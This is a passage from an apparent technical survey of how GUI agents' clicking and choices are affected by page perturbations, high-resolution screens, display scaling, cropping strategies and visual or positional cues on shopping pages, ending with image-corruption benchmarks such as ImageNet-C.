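Wang and colleagues also sorted typical errors into eight types. They say spatial errors (the first three types below) are the most common, but they give no counts.

| Type | Instruction | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Click region error | "Click on 'Done' button" | Chose the right button but clicked the wrong area |
| Location hallucination | "Click on 'Notifications' div" | Described the right menu entry but gave coordinates elsewhere |
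| Spatial reasoning error | "Click on the link to the left of 'Side effects'" | Named the right link, "Interactions", but clicked a link on the other side |
| Goal hallucination | "Click on the button above 'May 17th 2023'" | Chose a heart-shaped button to save the activity as a favourite |
| Instruction misinterpretation | "Click on 'Egypt'" | Decided to click the drop-down arrow beside the word |
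| Text matching bias | "Click on 'First Name' textbox" | Clicked the label above the box |
| Visual confusion | Type "bed sheets queen" in the search box | Mistook a pale button with faint text for the search box |
| Reasoning drift | "Click on 'Verizon' img" | Wrote that the image was at the bottom of the product details, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen |

The error types overlap. In the "Side effects" example, the model named the correct link and then clicked elsewhere, which also fits Wang and colleagues' definition of a location hallucination. Counting each type on original and zoomed pages would still help explain the zoom result, since smaller targets should mainly add click region errors, where the model aims at the right element and just misses it.

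Visual confusion is the type most closely tied to appearance. Wang and colleagues also give the example of a model that mistakes the formula bar in Google Sheets for the browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. An agent that identifies elements by such cues may fail when a theme changes the colours, even if every label is still readable.

### Relational instructions

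Replacing the target's name with a reference to its neighbour lowered hit rates far more than any change to the page.

| Model | Direct | Relational | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 45.0% | 41.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56.0 |

These results suggest how the models find elements, though they come from the original pages and don't measure the effect of changed appearance. A direct instruction usually contains words that are also on the screen, so a model can succeed by matching the text. With a relational instruction, it has to find the landmark, look in the stated direction and choose an element the instruction doesn't name. Relational instructions would suit pages that often change their colours because, unlike "click the blue button", they stay correct after a change of theme, but they are the kind these models follow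 worst.

Extra training on interfaces did not reliably help. UI-TARS-1.5 beat its base model by four points on direct instructions but trailed it by ten on relational ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that supervised training on labelled interface data teaches a model to match names and weakens its spatial reasoning, and that GTA1's reinforcement learning restored that reasoning. Three models are too few to establish this, and their training data also differed.

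Written reasoning reduced the gap for UI-TARS from 63.3 to 48.7 points, so without it the model was not using some of the available information needed to solve these items. GTA1 did worse with reasoning in every condition, perhaps because its training rewarded only coordinates.

Part of the gap may come from the instructions. On a busy page, several buttons may be above "Email", and the instruction gives no distance. Wang and colleagues rejected ambiguous items by hand, but the criteria they list concern matching text and element types, and they report no human score for comparison. The program also chooses the landmark after altering the page. Shuffling a page can change the nearest neighbour and therefore the instruction, so some of the flips on restyled pages may come from the new wording. A uniform zoom keeps the nearest neighbour the same unless the elements rearrange.

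The later *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) confirms that the weakness isn't limited to this dataset or these three models. It has 994 items made of contrasting instructions for seven spatial relations, including left and right, containment and position in a list. None of the 19 models tested clicked the correct element more than 32% of the time. When the researchers marked the two candidate elements on the screenshot, selection accuracy rose by 35 to 57 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the right candidates on a full screen, though the marks also give the models information that an agent in use would not have.

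Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5 on up to 25,000 screenshots, including altered ones. Its average hit rate on the original pages fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points, and the zoom still did significant harm in 23 of 24 comparisons. They adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters and do not claim that heavier training would also fail.

*BiGrounder* (2026) describes a model trained both to find elements from descriptions and to describe them. On UI-Vision, a test on desktop software, it scored 46.6% overall, compared with 26.9% for the model it was built on. The largest relative gain was on spatial instructions.

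## High-resolution screens and display scaling in ScreenSpot-Pro

Zooming out makes the elements of a web page smaller, which lowered hit rates in GUI-Perturbed. A monitor with more pixels can make targets even smaller. The extra pixels give a person sharper letters and icons, but the agent's program shrinks each screenshot to fit the pixel budget, so most of them never reach the model. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests single clicks in professional software on high-resolution screens. The best of the first models tested hit 18.9% of the targets.

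### How a sharper monitor shrinks the targets

Suppose an agent works on a 4K monitor (3840×2160) and its program shrinks every screenshot to 1280×720. Each side becomes a third as long, so an icon 24 pixels wide on the monitor is 8 pixels wide in the model's image. If the model picks a point 5 pixels to one side of the icon's centre, the program triples that error when it converts the position back to monitor coordinates. The click lands 15 pixels from the centre and misses the icon, which extends only 12 pixels to either side.

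At 200% display scaling, the operating system draws the same icon 48 pixels wide. It now extends 24 pixels to either side, and the same error still hits. In general, a click hits if

error in the model's image × shrink factor < half the target's width on the monitor

| Monitor | Display scaling | Icon on the monitor | Icon in the model's image | Error on the monitor | Half the icon's width | Result |
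|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080 | 100% | 24 pixels | 16 pixels | 7.5 pixels | 12 pixels | Hit |
| 3840×2160 | 100% | 24 pixels | 8 pixels | 15 pixels | 12 pixels | Miss |
| 3840×2160 | 150% | 36 pixels | 12 pixels | 15 pixels | 18 pixels | Hit |
| 3840×2160 | 200% | 48 pixels | 16 pixels | 15 pixels | 24 pixels | Hit |

The model receives almost the same picture in the first and last rows, because a 4K monitor at 200% scaling fits exactly as much content as a 1920×1080 monitor at 100%. A higher-resolution monitor therefore makes clicking harder only when its user fits more onto the screen.

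The calculation assumes that the model aims equally well at every size, but its aim may also get worse. Letters 10 pixels high shrink to about 3, so the model may no longer recognise the button.

A higher pixel limit reduces the problem. Anthropic gives a limit of 2576 pixels on the longer side and 3.75 million pixels in total for Claude Opus 4.7, so a 4K screenshot shrinks by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. The icon is then 16 pixels wide in the model's image, and a click with the 5-pixel error lands on it even without display scaling. A second monitor makes the problem worse. Two 1920×1080 screens side by side make an image 3840 pixels wide, which must shrink by a factor of 2.4 to fit the older Claude 4.6 models' limit of 1568 pixels on the longer side. One screen alone shrinks by a factor of 1.3.

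### How Li and colleagues built the test

ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. They cover three operating systems and 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel. Li and colleagues recruited experts with at least five years' experience of the software and asked them to do their normal work. When an expert pressed a shortcut key, a hidden tool captured the screen, and the expert drew a rectangle around an element and wrote an instruction for it. At least two annotators then checked every item and made sure it had only one right answer.

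The team favoured screens larger than 1920×1080 and turned display scaling off, so the test resembles the second row of the table above. In a later version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that about a third of the screenshots are 2560×1440, 17% are 3840×2160 and 11% are 3840×1080. The last is the size of two 1920×1080 monitors side by side, which the screenshot tool captured as one image.

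The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in the older ScreenSpot. On a 1280×720 image, those would be squares about 25 and 136 pixels wide. Many targets must be smaller than the average, because a few large ones raise it.

OS-Atlas-7B had the highest initial score, 18.9%, and UGround was second with 16.5%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 0.8%. OS-Atlas hit 28.1% of the targets with a text label but only 4.0% of the icons without one. Li and colleagues attribute part of this difference to a lack of knowledge, because professional programs are designed for users who already know what the icons mean, and web pages, the main source of training data, seldom show these icons.

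Scores have risen quickly since then. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues cited results of up to 80.5%. In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests of six models, giving each a single look at the full screenshot. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 70.1%. Icons are still harder than text, as it scored 50.2% on icons and 82.4% on text targets.

### Why the gap to easier tests is not a perturbation result

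Models do far better on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of the older test. Wang and colleagues collected the scores in the first three rows below from published results, and Liu and colleagues measured the last two.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8% | 27.6% | 61.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 89.7% | 42.0% | 47.7 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.4% | 50.1% | 42.3 |
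| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.8% | 49.7% | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 70.1% | 25.4 |

The two tests have no items in common, so the last column does not isolate the effect of high resolution. According to *GUI-Libra* (2026), ScreenSpot-v2 mixes phone, web and desktop screens, mostly below 2560×1440. Many of its images also show only part of a screen, because the original ScreenSpot cropped them. The tests therefore differ in software, instructions, share of icons and amount of surrounding content, as well as in resolution. Measuring a net drop requires testing the same items in both versions of the interface.

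For Qwen3.5-27B, the difference between the tests is 15 points on text targets and 43 points on icons. The larger difference on icons may be partly due to the software's unfamiliar symbols, since small size alone might be expected to affect text about as much. But icons also tend to be smaller than labelled buttons, so this comparison can't separate the effect of unfamiliar symbols from that of small size.

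The evidence on target size has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of four models fell as targets took up a smaller share of the image. They measured this on ScreenSpot-v2 rather than on their own test, and the small and large targets in ScreenSpot-v2 are different elements, often in different applications. *DiMo-GUI* (2025) reports that accuracy drops significantly as screenshot resolution rises, but that trend has the same limitation unless the researchers captured the same screens at every resolution.

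### Experiments that keep the task fixed

Liu and colleagues kept the instruction and target the same and changed only how much of the screenshot the model received. They cropped the screenshot around the target to 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of its area and compared the results with those for the full screenshot. Accuracy generally rose as the crop got smaller, peaked when 6.25% to 25% of the area remained, and then fell because the model lost useful surroundings.

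The best crop size varied with the model and the test, but the target's share of the image predicted the effect of cropping more consistently. Targets that covered more than 2% of the full screenshot generally became harder to hit after cropping. When cropping turned a miss into a hit, the target typically covered only 0.32% of the image in the first crop that worked. An average ScreenSpot-Pro target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, so it reaches 0.32% when the crop keeps about 22% of the screenshot, or a little under half its width and height.

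A suitable crop turned 24.1% of the misses into hits and 1.3% of the hits into misses. At those rates, a model that starts at 60% accuracy would gain about nine percentage points. A real agent would gain at most that much, because Liu and colleagues centred every crop on the right answer, which an agent doesn't know.

Cropping a screenshot both enlarges the target's share of the image and removes competing content. To study the second effect alone, Liu and colleagues kept each screenshot at its original size and placed one or three unrelated screenshots beside it. Accuracy fell for most models even though the target had not changed, so crowding is harmful by itself. The models that struggled most with small targets were not always the ones that crowding hurt most.

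Enlarging a finished screenshot helps much less. In *ScaleCUA* (2025), raising the input resolution above 1920×1080 brought no gain on two tests and sometimes a slight loss, but most images in those tests were no larger than that originally. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) tested enlarging a 1000-pixel crop by factors of two, three and four on all 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro items. A factor of three worked best and added 2.4 points. Enlarging a crop adds no detail, but it spreads a small icon over more of the patches that the model reads, which probably explains the gain. *Learning Active Perception via Self-Evolving Preference Optimization for GUI Grounding* (2025) reports that accuracy drops sharply when crops have too few pixels, and that too much enlargement may also do harm.

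Resolution can affect whole tasks differently from single clicks. In OpenApps, UI-TARS did best at the highest resolution in every theme except the dark one, perhaps because a larger screen reduces scrolling, a benefit that single-click tests don't measure. In *UI-CUBE*, Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) also ran all 226 of their business-software tasks at several screen resolutions. Their headline success rates, 67% to 85% on simple interactions and 9% to 19% on complex workflows, are grouped by type of task and don't isolate the effect of resolution.

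None of these experiments changes the operating system's scaling setting on a fixed screen, but the results of Liu and colleagues suggest part of the likely effect. Raising scaling from 100% to 200% quadruples a target's area, so the average ScreenSpot-Pro target would grow from 0.07% to 0.28% of the screenshot, close to the 0.32% at which cropping typically corrected a missed click. But only a quarter as much content would fit, and the rearranged layout could lower the success rate, as it did for the phone agent in B-MoCA.

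### Cropping before the click

An agent can get a crop for itself by looking twice. Li and colleagues call their simplest version of this ReGround:

1. The model receives the whole screenshot and gives a first position.
2. The program cuts a square of 1024×1024 pixels around that position from the original, unshrunk screenshot.
3. The model receives the crop with the same instruction and gives a second position.
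4. The program adds the crop's own position on the screen to the model's answer and clicks there.

If the crop starts at (2200, 600) and the model outputs (512, 300), the click goes to (2712, 900). If the program has enlarged the crop, it must divide the model's output by the enlargement factor before adding the crop's starting coordinates.

Li and colleagues compared ReGround with methods that look more often, using OS-Atlas-7B for all of them.

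| Method | All targets | Text | Icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the whole screen | 18.9% | 28.1% | 4.0% |
| Three rounds, each keeping the quarter of the image with the last prediction | 31.0% | 43.5% | 10.8% |
| Three rounds, each halving the width and height around the last prediction | 31.9% | 43.5% | 13.1% |
| ReGround, one crop of fixed size | 40.2% | 55.7% | 15.1% |
| ScreenSeekeR, a search directed by GPT-4o | 48.1% | 64.1% | 22.4% |

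ReGround more than doubled the hit rate by having the model make a second prediction on a crop around its first. At least 40% of the first predictions must therefore have landed close enough for the crop to include the target, although only 19% hit it. Even the best method missed more than three quarters of the icons, as one would expect if the model doesn't know what many of them mean.

The best crop size depends on the model. OS-Atlas scored 25.1% with crops of 512×512, 34.2% with 768×768 and about 40% with both 1024×1024 and 1280×1280. UGround did best at 768×768, with 28.8%. A crop that is too small cuts off useful context, and one that is too large exceeds what the model handles well.

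Training can teach a model to zoom by itself. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) describes a model, built on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, that narrows its view over several steps. It reached 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, about 11 points above the published score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The same training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score of 26.8% by 11.9 points.

Each extra look at the screen takes more time and money. According to Anthropic, a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 billed input tokens, and a zoomed view counts as another image. ReGround calls the model twice for each click, and ScreenSeekeR adds calls to a second, larger model. *RankGround* (2026) presents a cheaper method in which a small model ranks the possible crops, so the large model is called only once.

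Claude's own zoom function works differently from ReGround. Claude chooses a region and the developer's program returns it at full resolution, but Claude then gives the click in the coordinates of the full screenshot. The enlarged view helps Claude read small text and tell similar icons apart. It still has to translate what it saw into a position on the shrunken screenshot, so the gains from ReGround may not carry over fully. In Anthropic's internal tests, cutting every screenshot into quadrants and sending them separately did not improve Claude's accuracy.

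### When the first crop misses the target

The second look cannot succeed if the target lies outside the crop. A 1024×1024 crop misses the target when the first prediction is off by more than about 512 pixels horizontally or vertically, which can easily happen on a screen 3840 pixels wide.

Li and colleagues show an example with the instruction "delete file or folder". The correct button was in an open file manager, but the model's first prediction landed in a code editor window behind it. ReGround cropped the area around that prediction, and the model then clicked a file tab in the editor. The second prediction was more precise but still wrong. A user would see the agent click something unrelated, and without a record of the first prediction, it would be hard to tell that the error began there.

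ScreenSeekeR can recover from a bad first guess because it keeps several candidate areas. GPT-4o proposes areas likely to contain the target based on common software layouts, such as a "new" button often sitting near a "delete" button. ScreenSeekeR ranks these areas and searches them in order. After each search, GPT-4o checks whether the element found is the right one, and if not, the program moves on to the next area. In the example, it searched the file manager, then the bar at its top, where it found the button. GPT-4o's own hit rate was only 0.8%, but it could still identify useful areas to search.

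Asking the same model several times is a simpler way to get other candidates, but the agent then has to choose among them. Liu and colleagues took eight answers for each item, with some randomness in the model's output. For 5 to 11 of every 100 items, depending on the model, at least one of the eight was right although the model's single best answer was wrong. Choosing the answer closest to all the others recovered almost none of these items, and accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. The right position often appeared only once or twice among the eight, so this method chose an answer from the larger cluster of wrong ones. The check in ScreenSeekeR matters because it judges an element by what it is, not by how many answers agree on it.

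### Errors in the program and errors in the model

Operating systems that scale the display use two sets of coordinates. Physical pixels are the monitor's dots, and logical pixels are the units applications use to measure their windows. At 200% scaling, each logical pixel is two physical pixels wide and two tall, so a 4K monitor has 3840×2160 physical pixels and 1920×1080 logical ones.

Suppose the model correctly finds a button at the physical position (3000, 1200), which is (1500, 600) in logical coordinates. If the program sends the logical coordinates to a function that expects physical ones, the click lands 1500 pixels too far left and 600 too high.

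The reverse mistake is easy to make on a Mac, where the system measures clicks in logical units instead of physical pixels. According to Anthropic, a 16-inch MacBook Pro captures its screen at 3456×2234 pixels, and the program shrinks the image to about 1372×887. The middle of that image corresponds to physical position (1728, 1117) but logical position (864, 558). If the program doesn't divide the physical coordinates by two, it clicks in the bottom right corner whenever the model points at the centre.

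Model errors and program errors produce different patterns of missed clicks. A model that aims imprecisely scatters its clicks around the target, wherever the target is. A wrong scale factor moves every click in the same direction, and the distance grows with the target's distance from the top left corner of the screen, so buttons in that corner may still work. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide links faulty scaling to a consistent offset in one direction, small targets or lost detail to near misses, and vague instructions or look-alike elements to clicks on the wrong element.

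The most reliable way to find out whether the model or the program caused a missed click is to draw the model's answer on the image the model received. If the mark is on the button but the cursor went elsewhere, the program is at fault, and if the mark is off the button, the model is.

This check is especially important in studies of display scaling. At 100% scaling, logical and physical positions are identical, so a program that confuses them still works. The error appears only at higher settings such as 150% or 200%, where it would look as if larger buttons had made the agent worse.

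The August 2026 version of Anthropic's computer-use tool removes one source of these faults. Earlier versions required developers to specify the display size, and the service shrank oversized screenshots without notice. The new version doesn't need the display size, interprets every position in pixels of the screenshot it received, and returns an error for oversized images.

Sometimes the model itself gives coordinates in the wrong frame of reference. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) reports tests on 60 computer tasks, some of them with a screen magnifier. Qwen3-VL solved 20% of the tasks on a normal screen and none with the magnifier. It consistently gave positions for the full screen instead of the magnified part that was visible, so its clicks landed in the wrong place.

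### Recommended screen sizes

Anthropic's current documentation recommends small screens for agents, including those built on its newest models.

| Use | Recommended size |
|---|---|
| General desktop tasks | 1024×768 or 1280×720 |
| Web applications | 1280×800 or 1366×768 |
| Starting point when accuracy is poor | 1280×720 |
| Upper limit | 1920×1080 |

The company's May 2026 guide makes an exception for Opus 4.7, suggesting 1920×1080 as a starting point, and advises against images below 960×540 for any model. The company bases this advice on internal experiments and publishes no hit rates for the different sizes.

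A 1280×720 screen is within the pixel limit of all these models, so the program doesn't have to shrink the screenshot. The 24-pixel icon from the first example stays 24 pixels wide, and a 5-pixel error by the model is still 5 pixels on the screen. But less of each application fits on the screen, so the agent has to scroll more and open more menus.

An agent that works on its user's own computer can't always choose its screen. In that case, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming assistant, which can also operate a Mac, advises users to enlarge the text and controls within the application rather than change the display resolution. For the smallest targets, such as checkboxes and system tray icons, the May guide suggests using keyboard shortcuts or the Tab key instead of clicking.

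## Colour, size and position as influences on an agent's choices

Each task in ScreenSpot-Pro has one correct target, but many real requests leave the choice to the agent. Someone who asks for a good hotel near Yellowstone might accept several of the hotels on the page, and an agent that can click any of them accurately still has to pick one. Several experiments measure how much an option's colour, size or position affects that pick.

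### Restyling one item on a real page

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, used saved copies of five web pages listing laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news articles on NPR. On each page they chose the first item as the target and changed only its styling, not its wording or function. Their method, VAF (visual attribute factors), produces 48 variants of the target in eight groups: background colour, text colour, typeface, text size, card size (the card is the box that holds an item's picture, title and details), sharpness, position on the page and order in the list.

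Four agents browsed the pages: UI-TARS-7B, GLM-4.1V-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and OpenAI's computer-use agent. Each saw a window of 1280×1200 pixels and could scroll before clicking. The instruction was to find the best laptop, hotel or article, with no further criteria. Every agent made 50 attempts at each variant of each page.

Yu and colleagues recorded two rates. The click rate is the share of attempts in which the agent clicked inside the target's card. The mention rate is the share in which its written reasoning referred to the target, as judged by another language model. The table gives examples for each attribute, averaged over the five sites. The examples come from each agent's ten most-clicked and ten least-clicked variants, so the changes they show are larger than typical.

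| Attribute | Change to the target | Agent | Click rate | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Green | GLM | 28% → 77% | 41% → 40% |
| Background | Orange | OpenAI | 36% → 50% | 65% → 67% |
| Card size | 150% | Qwen | 32% → 68% | 55% → 65% |
| Order | Moved to the end of the list | OpenAI | 36% → 1% | 65% → 15% |
| Place | Moved to the sidebar | UI-TARS | 26% → 6% | 56% → 16% |
| Place | Moved to the header | GLM | 28% → 14% | 41% → 92% |
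| Sharpness | Whole card blurred by 4 pixels | OpenAI | 36% → 2% | 65% → 6% |
| Sharpness | Picture alone blurred by 1 pixel | Qwen | 32% → 6% | 55% → 57% |
| Text size | 24 pixels | UI-TARS | 26% → 41% | 56% → 58% |
| Typeface | Courier | UI-TARS | 26% → 37% | 56% → 69% |
| Text colour | Red | OpenAI | 36% → 42% | 65% → 70% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that background colour, card size, position and the sharpness of the whole card strongly influence the agents, while typeface, text colour and the sharpness of the picture matter little. Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by 11.7 points on average. Blurring the card hurt far more than blurring the picture, probably because the agents choose mainly by reading the text.

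Agents differ in ways that the averages don't show. A purple background cut GLM's click rate from 28% to 6% but raised that of OpenAI's agent from 36% to about 45%. The five variants that UI-TARS clicked most all changed the text size or typeface, which matter little overall. Blurring pictures by one pixel lowered Qwen's click rate by 26 points, yet the strongest blur, eight pixels, was not among its ten least-clicked variants. This is odd, because a real sensitivity to picture quality should grow with the blur.

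The significance tests also fit the conclusions only loosely. Some results do fit. Moving the target to the end of the list, blurring its card and six of the seven background colours had statistically significant effects, and blurring the picture did not. Others don't fit, since enlarging the card (*p* = 0.08 at 150%) and moving it to the sidebar (*p* = 0.28) had no significant effect, while three of the five text colours did. The Wilcoxon test used here works on ranked differences, so a small effect that goes the same way almost everywhere can be significant, and a large one that appears with only some agents or sites can fall short. Some variants also don't apply to every site, which leaves fewer comparisons.

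A card enlarged to 150% in both directions covers 2.25 times the area, so an imprecise click is more likely to land in it. Part of the gain from enlarging the card may therefore come from the larger target and not from a stronger preference.

### When clicks change and mentions do not

An agent can pass over an item because it didn't notice it, or because it noticed it but chose another. Comparing how often the agent mentions the item with how often it clicks it helps to tell these apart. When the target moved to the end of the list, OpenAI's agent almost stopped clicking it and mentioned it in only 15% of attempts, so it had mostly stopped looking before it got there. With the header, GLM mentioned the target more than twice as often as before but clicked it half as often, so it saw the item and chose something else.

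The green background raised GLM's click rate on the item by 49 percentage points but did not change how often GLM mentioned it. The simplest explanation is that the colour made the agent more likely to choose the item without making it more likely to notice it. But GLM clicked the green card in 77% of attempts and mentioned the item in only 40%, so in at least 37% it clicked an item that its reasoning never identified. This allows two other explanations. The written reasoning may leave out what determined the choice. Or the agent may have described one item and given coordinates that landed on another, as models sometimes did in GUI-Perturbed, in which case the colour would have caused a grounding error. Comparing the item named in the last line of reasoning with the item clicked would separate these cases, but Yu and colleagues do not report this.

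The mention rate is also a rough measure. The prompt told agents to begin by describing every item on the screen, so a mention may show only that the item was visible. The target was the first item on the page, so an agent that followed the prompt should nearly always have mentioned it, but the measured rates on the original pages were only 41% to 65%. Either the agents often ignored the instruction, or the judging model missed many mentions.

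### Randomised positions in a simulated shop

VAF always starts with the item in first place, so it can measure only the effect of moving it from there. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) randomises positions instead. Its simulated shop, ACES, shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and is asked to choose a good product for a typical person. It buys by calling an "add to cart" function, so an inaccurate click cannot affect the result.

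For each of eight product categories, such as staplers and washing machines, the researchers generated 500 screens. They shuffled the products and randomly altered the prices, ratings, review counts and promotional labels. They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices, which gives each product a score made up of contributions from its row, column, price and other features:

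chance of choosing a product = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

If the eight products are identical, only the row and column contributions differ. Putting the published estimates into the formula gives the chance of choosing each place:

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
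| Claude Sonnet 4 | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

If position had no effect, each place on the page would be chosen 12.5% of the time. All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. GPT-4.1 picks the top left corner more than a third of the time, while Claude picks it less than 12.5% of the time, so a shop could not arrange its page to be neutral for all three.

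A model's preference for a position can change when the company updates it. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row. The finished version favoured the top row, and this preference grew stronger between August and September 2025.

Telling the models to ignore position reduced the top-row contribution only from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of products, position still affected the models' choices, with Claude and GPT-4.1 favouring the first entry and Gemini the third. The effect therefore doesn't depend on how the models process images, although images may strengthen it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of sellers' influence on shopping agents, the agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65%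 when the products' other features gave it little reason to prefer one. With images, it chose by position almost every time.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* also shows how position can distort a measurement. Researchers often show each pair of products in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. An agent that always takes the first product will then choose each one exactly half the time, which looks like indifference.

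### Two products and a human comparison

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on pairs of products open in two browser tabs. The agents received the text of the pages but no screenshots, so the results concern order alone. In one version, the products differed in price and rating. In a second, the ratings were equal, and in a third, the prices were equal too.

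| Model | Price and rating differ | Ratings equal | Price and rating equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +92 | +93 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | −2 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | −38 | −24 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −27 | −40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −11 | −47 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35 | −54 | −43 |
| People | +4 | not tested | not tested |

The figures show the percentage-point change in the chance that an agent chooses a product when it views that product first. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost regardless of what it was, while most of the other models tended to choose the second when the products were closely matched. The order effect was significant for 13 of the 17 models when the ratings were equal, compared with four when price and rating both differed.

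The human order effect was measured in 30 people who made 50 choices each, and it is not significantly different from zero. Cherep and colleagues contrast it with agent effects of up to 90 points, but the people saw only pairs that differed in price and rating. On those pairs, 13 of the 17 models had no significant order effect either. People might also favour one side when two products have the same price and rating.

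Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compare five models with field data on human shoppers and distinguish looking at a product from choosing it. Across 7,000 sessions, the agents searched more extensively than people did. Both were less likely to look at products further down the list, but the effect was smaller for the agents. Agents looked least often at products in the middle of the list, a pattern absent from the human data. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort, which limits how much they deliberate before acting.

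### Preferences and planning failures

Deciding which item to click is part of planning. Grounding errors cannot explain the position effects in ACES, because the agent did not click anything. But a choice that depends on position is a planning failure only if the user ends up with a worse item, and that depends on which items the experiment offered.

| Experiment | Is one item best? | Comparison with people |
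|---|---|---|
| VAF, restyled item | Not defined; the prompt asks for "the best" without criteria | Earlier research on human attention only |
| ACES, shuffled products | Usually not; products trade price against rating and reviews | None |
| ACES, identical products except for one feature | Yes, the cheapest or the highest rated | None |
| Product pairs that differ in price and rating | Sometimes | 30 people, same pairs |
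| Product pairs with equal price and rating | Close to a tie | None |

When two products are equally good, the agent still has to pick one. Picking the second does the user no harm, but it matters a good deal to the seller of the first.

In the ACES tests with one best product, models sometimes chose another. When one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4o missed it 71.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 28.7%, GPT-4.1 15.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash never. The models' explanations suggest more than one cause. In some cases, the model treated all the products as identical, which is a failure to read the screen. In others, it recognised the best product but chose another, sometimes dismissing a lower price as a display error, which is a planning failure. Allouah and colleagues do not count how often each occurred.

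The position estimates imply much larger losses than these tests show. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top offsets a price increase of about 113%, and for GPT-4.1 about 91%. When one of eight identical products is discounted by 10%, the formula predicts that Claude will choose it about 14% of the time on average, and 30% of the time in the best place on the page. In the test, Claude chose it every time. So position doesn't act as a fixed bonus that outweighs any price difference. It seems to matter most when the products differ in several ways and no single comparison settles the choice, or when they hardly differ at all. The random price changes in ACES also rarely doubled a price, so the 113% estimate is near the limit of the data.

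Position has less effect when the prompt states a preference. When the prompt said the user was price-sensitive and told the model to ignore position, a place in the top row offset a price increase of only about 11% for Claude and 7% for GPT-4.1. When the prompt specified a budget, brand or colour, the newest models in ACES made almost no errors.

The evidence on colour and size is harder to judge, because VAF never gives the agent a criterion for choosing. No article on a news site is objectively the best. The Amazon target, however, was an HP laptop with 4 GB of memory and 64 GB of storage, which is unlikely to be the best laptop on a page of results. If a coloured background drew clicks to it, the agent probably made a worse choice than it otherwise would have. A direct test would give the agent a criterion, such as the most memory under $500, and put the green background on a laptop that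 fails it.

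## Blurred screenshots and whether image-corruption tests predict interface failures

When Yu and colleagues blurred a single item on a shopping page, OpenAI's agent almost stopped clicking it. Computer vision researchers have long blurred whole images to test programs that recognise objects in photographs. Blur, noise and compression are image corruptions, which damage a picture without changing what it depicts. A few lines of code can blur a thousand screenshots, while testing a new theme or layout requires an application that can redraw itself. If the same models withstood both blur and redesigns, developers could skip many of the redesign tests. No study appears to have checked this for GUI agents. The nearest evidence comes from photographs and one desktop benchmark, and it suggests a weak link.

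### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 kinds of object. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. They asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C, so that models would be tested on corruptions they had not seen. Few of the 15 corruptions can happen to a screenshot, because screenshots are not taken with a camera.

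| Group | Corruptions | Likely in a screenshot? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Hardly ever |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Only a mild blur, from resizing |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Only a change of brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | All except the distortion |

Some corruptions are harder than others for every model, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each corruption,

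corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five severities / sum of AlexNet's

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, scores 76.7%.

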